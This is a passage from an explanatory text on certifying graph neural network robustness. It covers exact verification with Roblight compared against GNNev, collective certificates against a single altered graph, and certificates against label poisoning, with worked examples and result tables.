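We can try this on the five-node path A–B–C–D–E with features 1, 0, 2, 0, 1, where C's output after two layers of addition is 8. Suppose the network classifies C as "yes" if the output is at least 5, and the attacker may delete one edge.

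| Partial graph | Possible outputs at C | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All four edges unknown | 2 to 8 | Undecided, so split on B–C |
| B–C deleted, no deletions left | 5 | Safe |
| B–C present, the others unknown | 4 to 8 | Undecided, so split on C–D |
| C–D deleted, no deletions left | 5 | Safe |
| B–C and C–D present, the others unknown | 6 to 8 | Safe |

The prediction is therefore robust to one deletion. The last row covers A–B and D–E together. On larger graphs, a single calculation like this can rule out a huge number of attacks.

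Roblight also uses locality to save time. When an edge changes, it recalculates only the states that the change can reach, and it splits first on the edges closest to the node in question. On the Cora citation network, these techniques and a reordering that gives tighter bounds cut the average running time from 5.1 seconds to 0.002 seconds for predictions that every version of the program could settle.

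Lu and colleagues compared Roblight with GNNev, a verifier from *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) that translates the problem into equations and inequalities for a commercial solver. They used four-layer networks with 32 numbers per state and let the attacker delete up to 1, 2, 5 or 10 edges. Each problem had a 300-second time limit. The table gives the results for sum aggregation, and each program's average time includes only the problems it finished.

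| Dataset | Nodes | Problems | Solved by Roblight | Average time | Solved by GNNev | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 10,832 | 10,826 | 0.22 s | 8,122 | 23.27 s |
| CiteSeer | 3,312 | 13,248 | 13,228 | 0.13 s | 12,367 | 15.20 s |
| Cornell | 183 | 732 | 732 | 0.01 s | 675 | 14.39 s |
| Texas | 183 | 732 | 732 | 0.01 s | 655 | 10.42 s |
| Wisconsin | 251 | 1,004 | 1,001 | 0.30 s | 853 | 22.11 s |

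Many of the predictions were fragile. For 580 of the 2,708 papers in Cora, deleting a single link could change the predicted topic. On the MUTAG molecules, where the attacker could add or delete between one and five bonds, the prediction was robust in only 58 of 1,128 tests. The MUTAG result is not necessarily a fault, because changing a molecule's bonds makes it a different substance, and its correct label may change too.

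Lu and colleagues know of no exact results for networks with more than four layers and 32 numbers per state. Chemprop and GraphCast use states roughly ten times that size or more. Roblight also covers only changes to edges, not to features.

### One attacker, one altered graph

An auditor of a social network may care less about one prediction than about how many an attacker could change at once. Certifying each node separately and counting the successes implicitly lets the attacker alter the graph in a different way for each node, although all the predictions come from the same graph.

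Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, introduced a certificate that requires the attacker to choose one altered graph. It starts from existing certificates for single nodes. Let $p_n$ be the smallest number of feature changes for which node $n$ has no such certificate, and let $b_m$ be the number of changes the attacker makes at node $m$. The certificate then solves this problem:

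$$\max\sum_n t_n\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{m\in F(n)} b_m\ \ge\ p_n t_n\ \text{ for every } n,\qquad \sum_m b_m\le r$$

Here $F(n)$ is the receptive field of $n$, $r$ is the attacker's total number of changes, and $t_n$ is 1 if the prediction at $n$ might change and 0 otherwise. Because of locality, only changes inside $F(n)$ can affect the prediction at $n$. Subtracting the maximum from the total number of nodes gives the number of predictions guaranteed to stay the same.

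For example, in a two-layer network on a path of 100 nodes, each feature change can affect at most five predictions. If every prediction is certified against one change but not two, an attacker must make at least two changes within a prediction's receptive field to alter it. Ten changes can therefore alter at most 10 × 5 ÷ 2 = 25 predictions.

| Changes allowed | Guaranteed when certified separately | Guaranteed collectively |
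|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 95 |
| 10 | 0 | 75 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |

On the Citeseer citation network, the collective method let Schuchardt and colleagues certify an average of 351.73 feature deletions, up from 7.18. Each calculation took about 0.29 seconds because they allowed fractional values of $b_m$ and $t_n$, which makes the problem much easier and can only make the guarantee more cautious. The networks in this experiment predicted by voting over many randomly altered copies of the graph, and the single-node certificates were probabilistic.

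The improvement came entirely from no longer counting attacks that would need several different graphs at once; the networks themselves did not become more robust. The certificate also guarantees only how many predictions will survive an attack, not which ones. On the path, an attacker with 10 changes can threaten any node, so the guarantee for 75 of them gives a particular user little assurance about their own node.

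If the attacker can add edges, locality no longer helps, because one new edge can bring any node into another node's receptive field. The certificate then has to treat every prediction as depending on the whole graph.

Later work has extended collective certificates to other attacks. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) covers attackers who add new nodes, and it also relies on locality. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) covers attackers who change labels in the training data. These changes can alter the weights, which all nodes share, so a limited receptive field doesn't confine the damage. The method still certifies far more predictions together than one at a time, because the attacker must use the same set of altered labels against all of them. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure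 Poisoning* (2026) also covers changes to the graph used in training, and its certificate for labels works on large graphs such as ogbn-arxiv, a network of scientific papers.

### Stating the property

Verification can find a fault that testing misses if someone can state the correct behaviour. Reachability, for example, has an exact definition, so a verifier could have exposed the network that judged reachability by distance. It could have searched for a node that the network marks as unreachable even though the node is within two steps of the source, and nobody would have had to read the weights.

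Nobody can write a similar definition of toxicity. An auditor who suspects that a toxicity model flags every molecule containing chlorine can state that property and try to verify it, but the suspicion has to come from a source other than verification, such as an explanation or a pattern in the errors.

A certificate also doesn't explain the prediction it covers. A network that gives the same answer for every graph is robust to every change. Similarly, if a toxicity model's predictions depend only on whether a molecule contains chlorine, they are perfectly robust to changes in the bonds, whether or not chlorine makes the molecule toxic.

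Verifiers could, however, check explanations that other methods produce. Roblight lets the user choose which edges the attacker may change. If we choose all the edges outside an explanation and allow any number of deletions, a proof of robustness shows that the explanation is sufficient whichever of those edges are deleted. The last row of the five-node example is such a proof. As long as B–C and C–D remain, C's output stays between 6 and 8, so those two edges are enough for the answer yes. A verifier would cover all the possible deletions, while tests such as EST can only sample them, but for now verifiers can do this only in small networks.
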